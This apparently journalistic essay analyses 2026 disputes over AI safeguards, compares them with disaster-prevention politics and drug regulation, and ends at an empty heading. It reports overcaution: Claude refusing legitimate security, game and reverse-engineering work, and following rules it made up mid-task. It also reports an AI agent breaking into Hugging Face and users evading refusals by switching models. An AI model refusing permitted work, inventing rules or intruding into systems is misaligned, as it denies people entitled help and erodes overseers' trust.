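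The fallback model had also improved. Blocked biology questions went to Opus 4.8 in June and to the newer Opus 5 by August, so users got better answers even when the classifier blocked their questions by mistake.

Anthropic did loosen its cybersecurity rules. In June the classifiers had blocked requests to find software vulnerabilities. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company's explanation that false positives fell by 60% "in part" because users could now make these requests, though they could not ask the model to write programs that exploit the vulnerabilities. Blocking a task counts as a mistake once the rules allow it, so a company can reduce its false positives by changing the rules as well as by improving the classifier.

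The government had restricted Fable 5 over a report in which the model identified vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic let everyone use the model's successor to find vulnerabilities. This may well have been sensible, since defenders must find them before they can fix them. Anthropic also said that neither its staff nor outside testers had found a critical way around the new safeguards. But Anthropic gave users some of the reduced friction they wanted by widening what it permitted, and the wider permission also applied to attackers.

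On the day it launched Fable 5, before most people had tried it, Anthropic said that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and that it would reduce false positives as quickly as it could. Complaints may have sped this up, but the evidence does not prove that they made Anthropic loosen the safeguards. Axios described the September changes as an answer to a major criticism from developers and as part of an effort to keep customers.

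Anthropic also added restrictions in the autumn. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reported developers' complaints on November 1 that the new rule blocked even work commissioned by clients, with no exemption. According to users cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, Opus 5.5 also refused to help with reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). Invisible harm doesn't explain this dispute very well, because a cloned game is easy for its original maker to find, and the developers objected that the rule also blocked legitimate work.

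### When users can't tell a safeguard from a fault

Users of Google's Gemini also complained in August. Shapiro (2026), in *Is Google deliberately 'dumbing down' Gemini?*, lists endless loops of text, lost context, replies in the wrong language and tighter usage limits. Some suspected that Google had made the model worse on purpose. These complaints are about quality and usage limits, so they shouldn't be counted as objections to safeguards. Writers have complained on forums that Gemini's safety filters block harmless fiction, but scattered posts aren't enough to tell whether such blocks became more common that month.

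In a clearer case from an earlier dispute, Techzine reported that changes to Gemini had disrupted apps for people recovering from trauma. One of them, InnerPiece, served people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse, and a filter against disturbing content now blocked their accounts of their experiences as too explicit to process. A developer named Darcy said this was especially harmful because it cut off vulnerable people in the middle of telling their story.

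Confusion between safeguards and faults arose again with Claude in late November. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a wave of accusations that Claude was secretly spoiling users' work, especially machine learning research. Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, denied this and said that some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made up for itself during a long task. On his account, this behavior was a defect in the model rather than a safeguard.

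Users had some reason to be suspicious. Screenshots of the June system card, with its paragraph about hidden interventions, were circulating again, although Anthropic had dropped that policy more than five months earlier. Arbus also confirmed that the company had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training, leaving it roughly as capable in those areas as Opus 5.5. Such a limit doesn't trigger a block or a notice, so a user who gets a poor answer can't easily tell whether the limit, a defect or an ordinary mistake caused it. The June apology had settled what Anthropic would do about one safeguard, but it had not restored these users' trust.

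### Lost satisfaction, lost support and lost customers

The complaints about Opus 4.7 and about Fable 5's classifiers were mostly about harmless work that the safeguards should have let through. A person can make that complaint and still want the company to stop people building biological weapons. In July, Grush (2026) wrote in *I used to love Claude* that Claude increasingly mistook innocent questions for something nefarious, which is also an objection to its accuracy. The strongest sign of falling support, rather than just dissatisfaction, is the reaction to the hidden limit on AI research, where some critics rejected the purpose as well as the method. But these are mostly the views of researchers, developers and journalists who post in public, so they don't show what most users thought.

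There is little evidence that people left because of safeguards. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between different AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla was in a good position to know, but also sells a service that becomes more useful when people stop relying on one model. There is also a single case of actual switching. Pietro Schirano, one of the developers who complained in November, built a tool that sent work intended for Claude to OpenAI's Astra or to another model, Neon.

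Price seems to have mattered more. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, an August press report, linked Fable 5's weak uptake to cheaper models and to businesses trying to control their spending. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 in July at a significantly lower price. Competition was already affecting what Anthropic offered. Willison (2026) observed on July 12 that the company had again extended subscribers' access to Fable 5 after OpenAI released a model of the same class.

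According to the August report, businesses were also spending more on Anthropic's own Opus 5 than on Fable 5 within weeks of Opus 5's release. Opus 5 was cheaper, and when Fable 5's safeguards blocked a biology question, Opus 5 answered instead. Sales figures alone can't show whether biology customers who chose Opus 5 did so to save money, to avoid paying for a model whose safeguards kept sending their questions to Opus 5, or both.

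## Who pays for a safeguard, who gains, and what companies do about it

When a customer leaves because of a safeguard, the developer loses money, but the attacks the safeguard prevents would mostly have hurt strangers, such as the patients of a hospital with old software. Economists call an effect on outsiders an externality. This one would exist even if everybody could see the averted harm, because the developer would still receive little of the benefit.

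### The company's calculation and society's

For society, a safeguard is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs:

society's gain = averted harm − safety friction − running cost

A company that cares only about profit makes a different calculation:

company's gain = penalties avoided − profit lost when users leave − running cost

The penalties are the lawsuits, fines, lost business and government restrictions that the company would face if the harm occurred and somebody traced it to the model.

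Suppose a safeguard prevents $100 million of harm a year, costs legitimate users $20 million in lost time and worse work, and costs the company $3 million to run. Society gains $77 million. The company avoids $10 million in penalties but loses $15 million in profit to rivals, so the safeguard leaves it $8 million worse off. The lost profit isn't a loss to society because the rivals earn it.

This gap widens when harm is invisible, because a developer pays nothing for harm that nobody traces to its model. If better investigations doubled the expected penalties to $20 million, the company in this example would gain $2 million by keeping the safeguard.

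The company's incentives can also lead it to block too much. Friction costs it money only when users leave, so it can ignore the annoyance of those who stay. A company that fears a scandal may block requests that would have done almost no harm.

### Why the beneficiaries rarely organise

The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to defend their common interests. Each member gains only a little and gets it whether or not they help, so most leave the work to others. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily. The people an AI safeguard protects are an extreme case because they don't know it protects them.

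The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on many people or a few. His four types, with examples from AI, are:

| | Costs spread widely | Costs fall on a few |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits spread widely | Majoritarian politics: a brief check on every user | Entrepreneurial politics: strict biology and cybersecurity classifiers |
| Benefits go to a few | Client politics: a rule that shields large developers from competition | Interest-group politics: the block on cloning games |

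Most safeguards that caused disputes in 2026 belong at the top right, because they protect the public at large while a few companies and professions bear most of the cost. Wilson thought such policies needed an "entrepreneur", such as a campaigner or politician who could rouse the public, often with the help of a scandal. Critics who suspect that companies use safety as a pretext in effect move the same safeguards to the bottom left.

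### What happens when blocked users can go elsewhere

A blocked customer can switch to another company or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that training, and they don't have to run a classifier.

Security professionals repeatedly described this kind of switching in 2026. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reported that limits meant for malicious hackers were hindering people who defend networks or legally look for ways to attack software. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, said in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the dispute, that researchers can hardly confirm a flaw is dangerous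 if they can't try to reproduce it. Chris Thompson, head of RemoteThreat, said the restrictions were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as the GLM family.

Secrecy is another reason to switch. Crowdfense, another company in the InternetUA report, looks for vulnerabilities and writes exploits on its own systems so that the material never leaves them. An undisclosed vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense might well do this even if commercial models never refused.

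Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to switch AI models while responding to a break-in. According to *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an AI agent had gained access to some of the company's data and credentials through tens of thousands of automated actions. A commercially hosted model refused on safety grounds to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* traces the attack to an accident at OpenAI and describes how Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later refused another team's security requests.

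A product engineer tells a similar story in ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that needed a one-line fix, but then a safeguard stopped the work. GLM 5.3, running on European servers, confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair. The engineer argues that criminals use models without safeguards, so the restrictions leave defenders worse off.

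*The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research arm, Talos, argues that the balance changed within months because open-weight models closed most of their reasoning gap with commercial models, which had been good enough to justify their friction.

These accounts are good evidence that open-weight models can do much of this work, but weaker evidence about attackers, because they all come from defenders and legal researchers. Still, an attacker would probably find switching no harder than a company with lawyers and confidentiality rules does.

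In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier (2026) adds that the Czech company Aisle reproduced the vulnerability-finding results of Anthropic's Mythos with a smaller, cheaper model. Aisle made up the difference with a more sophisticated harness, the software that gives a model its tools and tasks. Schneier puts any remaining American lead at a few months. That could give defenders with early access enough time to find and repair important flaws, so a safeguard may help for a while even if displacement eventually defeats it. This evidence doesn't cover biology, where displacement may be quite different.

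Displacement reduces a safeguard's value to society more than its value to the company. If 80% of the harm in the earlier example would happen anyway with other models, the safeguard averts only $20 million and society loses $3 million by keeping it. But the company still avoids most of the penalties, since investigators would trace the harm to another company's model. A developer that wants only to protect its reputation may therefore keep a safeguard that no longer benefits the public, while one more worried about sales may drop a safeguard that still benefits the public.

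### Data retention and the customers who could negotiate

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule burdened even customers whose requests no classifier ever blocked. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that skilled attackers can spread a job over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. It may also miss a thief using a customer's stolen credentials.

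Keeping the data also creates problems. According to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, Anthropic can hold a flagged exchange for up to two years, and Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, returns an error when an account with zero retention calls a model that requires storage, according to its documentation. Banks, law firms and drug companies also work under rules about who may see certain records. Some would have had to notify all their customers and rewrite contracts before letting Anthropic hold the data.

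Anthropic responded by letting customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems search the records for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the cloud provider bills for storage. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says both companies face a conflict between the need for closer monitoring and customers' demand for control.

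More than 100 customers helped develop Anthropic's system, and the company consulted every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. As Olson's theory would predict, a small group with a lot at stake got a safeguard redesigned around its needs. These customers also benefit from monitoring, because it can reveal that somebody has stolen their credentials.

The arrangement probably gives up some protection. A customer's own staff are well placed to catch a thief or a dishonest colleague, but they shouldn't be the ones reviewing warnings if the customer itself is the misuser. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its page of rules for its most capable models, also allows eligible customers to temporarily use zero retention for their internal applications during the changeover. Real-time classifiers still check their requests, and Anthropic can withdraw the option.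 But Anthropic introduced retention because it considered real-time checks insufficient, so this exception weakens the safeguard in response to customers' objections.

### Trusted access and who is left out

Trusted access is a similar compromise over blocked requests. Axios reported at the launch that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Its November successor, Mythos 5.2, is also open only to approved partners.

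Other security workers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's program permits tasks such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking fixes. Riskier work, such as writing exploits under controlled conditions, requires further levels of approval. Even vetted users complain that responses are inconsistent. InternetUA reports that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

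The engineer at ./techtipsy objected to the terms of Anthropic's programme. Applicants had to wait several business days, submit a passport or other identity document, and give up any exemption from data retention, and approval wasn't guaranteed. A company under attack can't wait that long, and a small firm with confidential data may have to choose between privacy and a model that will help with security.

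Large customers can ask their account manager at Anthropic about restricted models and privacy controls. Freelancers, students and people without an accepted document have fewer options. Trusted access may therefore make a strict safeguard easier to keep, because it satisfies the organisations most able to fight the safeguard, and the people still affected are mostly those with the least influence over it.

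### What makes companies keep safeguards anyway

Liability brings a developer's incentives closer to society's by making it pay for some of the harm its carelessness causes. Amodei wants new AI laws to leave this liability intact but doesn't think it is enough by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Victims have to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm, which is difficult after an anonymous cyberattack. Damages are also limited by what the company can afford, so liability covers the smallest share of losses in the worst disasters.

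Safeguards can benefit a company by improving its reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees who joined because of some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and that the same sometimes happens with customers and the media. This success is self-reported, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. The method also favours practices that outsiders can easily recognise, such as a public promise, over those that are harder to recognise, such as a good classifier.

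Shared minimum standards address the fear that a careful company will lose customers to a careless one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts 20 companies that have joined voluntary commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul. Twelve had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and nine of those included conditions for halting a model's release. Such standards work best when every serious competitor accepts them, and they do little about models that people have already downloaded.

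The law makes some of these promises binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for this law and for rules in New York and the European Union. However, the California law leaves each company to define its own danger thresholds, so a company can comply with its framework and still have weak safeguards if the framework requires little.

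### Promises that depend on rivals

Two leading companies account for competition in their frameworks. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, but it dropped that general commitment when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blames "a collective action problem": if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

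The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic promises to keep at least as strong as they are now. The policy therefore does not permit Anthropic to remove its biology classifiers on the grounds that a rival has none.

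Anthropic's promises depend more on its rivals for future models that could greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it promises to match or exceed their protections. It makes no equivalent promise for when a close competitor has weak protections, which is when commercial pressure would be strongest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then.

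OpenAI's clause is more direct. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025 that the company might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's conditions included announcing the change publicly and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause qualifies the main rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which forbids releasing a highly capable model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

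A company's safety framework can also depend on what rivals release, even if it doesn't mention them. Meta's thresholds, as METR quotes them, depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gives the same help as one already available could fall below them. OpenAI measures help with known biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures help with novel ones against the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from justifying each new model by saying it adds little to the last one. But it can also require a safeguard that is nearly useless because people can get the same help from another model.

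A reasonable argument for these clauses is that a safeguard everyone can avoid has drawbacks and hardly any benefits. The danger is that each company may cite another's weaker safeguards to justify relaxing its own, and the company that judges whether this is justified also profits from doing it.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Anthropic has nevertheless held back products because its safeguards weren't good enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 30 statement that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause delayed some launches. Separately, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend).

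These delays can erase a company's lead and take staff away from other work. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei pointed out that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. In August, OpenAI was similarly slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyberattack capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

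Investors didn't seem to mind. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks, but it doesn't support the idea that investors always punish caution.

A company loses less by withholding a model from the public if it can still use the model itself. In August, Anthropic had no plans to release the stronger Model 2, but its staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data. This doesn't fully explain Anthropic's restraint, because the company also limited its own use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

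The pause could still make commercial sense. The government's June order took Fable 5 away from every customer for 19 days, so Anthropic had good reason to think that weak classifiers could cost it far more than a late launch. It also needed to repair its reputation among safety researchers, several of whom had broken with the company. Or its leaders may have been willing to lose money to protect strangers, as Amodei says they have been many times before. Each of these motives would have led to the same decision, so the pause doesn't show which mattered most.

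Pausing a model's release has one political advantage over using a strict classifier. People know immediately when Claude refuses their question, but they can't easily tell what they are missing when Anthropic holds back a model they have never used.

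## Whether voters and officials reward prevention

Governments can require safeguards that companies wouldn't keep by choice, but elected officials are unlikely to do so if they would lose votes for it. AI safeguards are too new for there to be much evidence from elections. Natural disasters are easier to study, because the American government has long spent money on preventing damage and on helping victims afterwards, and voters have had many chances to respond.

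### Votes for disaster relief

The best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They used federal records to work out how much the government spent in each county on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They combined these amounts with disaster damage records and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

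They compared each county with itself over time to separate the effect of spending from other influences on votes. Their model adjusts for lasting differences between counties, national swings in each election year, recent disaster damage and the previous vote for the president's party. This let them check whether that party did better than expected where spending had risen.

When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a reward as large as the one for relief. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

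The estimated reward for relief may be too high because counties that had supported the president's party received more relief, and adjusting for past votes can't account for every sign that a county was about to swing. But this bias seems less likely to hide a reward for preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so the main problem probably isn't that a later president got the credit. Large projects earned no more votes than small ones. Who received the money made the clearest difference. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief paid to communities for work such as clearing debris did not. Cleared streets are easy to see, so voters seem to have responded to personal benefit and not just visibility. This fits Rose's prevention paradox better than the idea that prevention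 goes unrewarded because it is invisible.

We can learn little about preparedness from the same test, because only 0.4% of that money went to individuals. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that voters can't see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations. This explanation is the closest to the problem of averted harm, but they didn't test it separately.

### Where the figure of $15 comes from

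Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of damage. They reached this figure in four steps.

1. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1% more reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so a 0.105% reduction was worth about $49.4 million.
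3. Spending 1% more on preparedness over two cycles cost about $6.7 million. Dividing the saving by this cost gives $7.37 for each dollar.
4. A levee goes on preventing damage for years, but it wears out, and a saving in the future is worth less than one today. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% wear and 4% interest a year, which over four years come to about 26% and 17%.

Adding up the savings from all future cycles then gives:

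value of $1 of preparedness = $7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The estimate of $15 saved per dollar spent is imprecise. Even if the assumptions about wear and interest are right, the margin of error around the 0.105% allows anything from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar would save less if the government funded the best ones first. Even $3 would be a good return, though, so voters were giving presidents no reason to make a very profitable investment. At $15, spending an extra dollar per American would have cost $291 million and brought a net gain of about $4 billion.

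Healy and Malhotra could estimate averted harm because thousands of counties had different amounts of protection. An AI company usually applies a safeguard to all its users at once, so there is no unprotected group for comparison.

### What people say they want

Votes alone can't show whether people dislike prevention or just don't know who paid for it. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024; printed in the Journal of Politics in April 2026), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should put spending on prevention first, while 20% chose relief. Strong majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

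Approving of prevention in a survey is easy, so Gilens and colleagues looked for signs that respondents meant it. Before mentioning prevention, they asked respondents to write what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% brought up relief. Respondents also read arguments for both kinds of spending, and prevention kept nearly all of its lead over relief.

In another test, respondents rated four versions of a governor seeking re-election, who had increased spending on prevention, relief, both or neither. Each increase came with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did. It also increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

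The experiment differs from a real election in two ways that favour prevention. The survey told respondents whether the governor had increased spending on prevention, which few voters find out. The relief was also abstract, since respondents neither saw a flooded town on the news nor received a cheque in the post.

Gilens and colleagues found only 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt solely with disaster prevention. Eleven were referendums that legislatures had put on general election ballots, and voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums in a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the average. Still, some of these measures cost billions of dollars, so the results suggest that voters will pay for prevention when asked.

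Both sides of the debate cite a $4.1 billion flood-control measure that California voters approved in 2006 with 64% of the vote. Gilens and colleagues say it shows that surveys predict behavior, because a poll before the election had found 60% support. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters needed to see a disaster first, because the vote came a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans and the supporters' ballot argument mentioned Katrina.

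Public interest in prevention may not last after a disaster. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions were different, and repairs had continued between the surveys, so interest probably fell less than the drop from 30% to 2% implies.

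### Voters who lack information and legislators who misjudge them

Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino interpreted this as a preference for relief, while Gilens and colleagues interpreted it as strong support for preparedness, because the government's actual share for preparedness was only about 3%. The second interpretation seems closer to the truth, but people who know little about two options often divide money between them fairly evenly, so the answers may be a poor guide to how much people care about either.

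Bechtel and Mannino also tested whether evidence of averted harm changes minds. They told some participants that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Participants who had read nothing about this gave preparedness about $44 million on average, and those who had been told gave about $5 million more. That difference was only a twentieth of the budget, and few safeguards will ever have evidence of such large savings. Some people may have doubted the figure, and others may have felt that the government had to help victims whatever the return.

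Participants who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than other participants. Price made a modest difference in a separate question about a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Support was about 63 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million, and less than five points higher when it cost $2 million.

Legislators also contribute to the problem. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. The 2035 Initiative's summary of the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators typically think the public cares more about help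 after a disaster.

These findings suggest two different problems. A legislator who misjudges public opinion might change course after seeing a good poll. One who knows that people want preparedness, but doesn't expect to win votes with it, has no reason to change. That expectation may be correct, because if Healy and Malhotra's results still hold, relief wins more votes than preparedness even though people want preparedness.

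### What would tell the explanations apart

The findings are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely learn who provided it. The imaginary governor got credit because respondents learned from the survey who had provided it.

Local news can also build support for prevention. For *Local News Reporting and Mass Attitudes on Infrastructure Investment*, Trexler and Mullin (2024) had people read invented news stories about infrastructure that needed maintenance. UCLA Luskin's *Downsizing local news contributes to crumbling infrastructure* reports that a few extra paragraphs of local detail raised support for spending by as much as 10%. The extra paragraphs also made readers more willing to vote out politicians who had neglected maintenance.

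Officials also seem to respond to coverage. Mullin and Hansen (2023) argue in *Local News and the Electoral Incentive to Invest in Infrastructure* that politicians underspend because voters see the costs of an investment before its benefits. In their experiment, as Gilens and colleagues describe it, some local officials learned that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding. Those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a large tax increase.

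The closest thing to a real election test is Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s. It gave 57 communities up to $1 million each for disaster preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders, so people were more likely to hear of it. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in vote share for the Democrats, the president's party, between 1996 and 2000 was about 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. However, the government chose the communities, which may have differed from other places in ways that also affected the vote.

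Better information about voters' views might not be enough to change how legislators vote. Matsusaka (2025) examined 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 laws and found that they matched majority opinion in the legislator's district 66% of the time. Legislators' own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did, and media attention was not reliably linked to how often votes matched district opinion. If the same is true of votes on prevention, legislators could ignore even an accurate poll of their constituents.

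Voters may also distrust the people who spend the money. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. Rational voters in this model keep re-electing politicians who they know spend too little on prevention. Gilens and colleagues found that fear of corruption deterred few people from supporting prevention in general. That fear may matter more for AI, where some critics already suspect companies of using safety as an excuse to hold back competitors.

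Each explanation predicts a different result in an experiment.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters don't know who provided prevention | Publicise a random selection of projects before an election | The officials responsible gain votes where people heard about them |
| Voters approve but care more about other issues | The same | People know whom to credit but vote as they would have anyway |
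| Officials misjudge voters | Show accurate polls to a random group of legislators | These legislators support more prevention |
| Officials follow their own ideology | The same | Their beliefs about voters change but their decisions don't |
| Voters distrust the spending | Publicise projects with and without an independent audit | Only the audited projects win votes |

The information explanation currently has the most evidence behind it, but much of that evidence comes from surveys and studies of hypothetical politicians. Opinion polls about AI rules have a similar weakness because they measure approval, not what a politician gains by acting on it.

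Short thinks officials should be bolder about spending on disaster prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), he says a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain that it prevents serious losses and suffering. An AI safeguard that blocks thousands of harmless questions could easily count as wasteful.

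### How fear of blame shapes decisions

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians usually try harder to avoid blame than to win credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. To avoid blame, politicians may hand a difficult decision to somebody else, copy what everyone else is doing, or choose a more damaging policy if nobody will connect the damage with them.

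Criticism after disasters can lead governments to favor relief over prevention. Federal emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that the growing focus on relief came partly from criticism after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The critics had focused on failures to help victims. An agency that wanted to avoid the same criticism would improve its relief work, even if stronger buildings would have saved more. In the years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 this had fallen to 5 cents.

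Fear of blame can also produce too much prevention. Healy and Malhotra mention airline security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as a possible example. An official who removes an airport check will be blamed for the next attack, but nobody will blame an official for the hours passengers spend in line if the check stays.

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 fits this pattern. If officials had ignored Amazon's warning and an attack had followed, investigators would have found the warning. The 19-day shutdown also did harm, but no hospital could easily show that a particular patient was worse off because of it. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of fear of blame, because they would have done the same if they believed the danger was serious.

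### The opposite bias in drug approval

Economists have studied the bias towards too much caution most closely in the approval of new medicines. A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a useful one. The victims of a harmful drug are identifiable, with doctors and lawyers to speak for them, and the regulator is on record as having approved the drug. Patients who die waiting for a useful drug die of a disease they already had, and their families may never know that the drug existed.

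The modern American system of drug approval grew out of the thalidomide disaster. This sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States, and President Kennedy gave her an award in 1962. Kelsey got credit for preventing harm because people could see in Europe what would have happened without her. The same year, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

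In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effects of the 1962 drug law. He used the market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The actual number fell to less than half its earlier level, and there was little sign that the new drugs were any better. Peltzman concluded that patients had lost far more from missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

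Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and that it fell in other countries too. Some of the drugs that never reached the market may also not have worked. Experts who reviewed more than 3,000 products that had reached the market before the law judged about three in ten ineffective.

The benefits lost to a delay are as hard to measure as the harms prevented by a safeguard. Estimates of either can be wrong because they depend on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors then found that practolol could damage patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

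The imbalance in blame is easier to establish than the harm it causes. Alexander Schmidt, who led the FDA in the mid-1970s, said he couldn't find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

This began to change when the people waiting for drugs became visible. AIDS activists protested outside the FDA in 1988, and the agency created faster routes for drugs against deadly diseases. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter later found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the diseases they treated had wealthier patient groups and more news coverage. In 1992 Congress introduced fees on drug companies to pay for faster reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that these faster reviews had saved at least 140,000 years of life and led to the loss of at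 most 56,000. But Carpenter and colleagues found, also in 2008, that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

The right amount of caution depends on the disease. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated that the usual statistical standard for drug trials was much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. A single threshold for every kind of medical or security question would probably also be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

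### When an AI model refuses medical or security help

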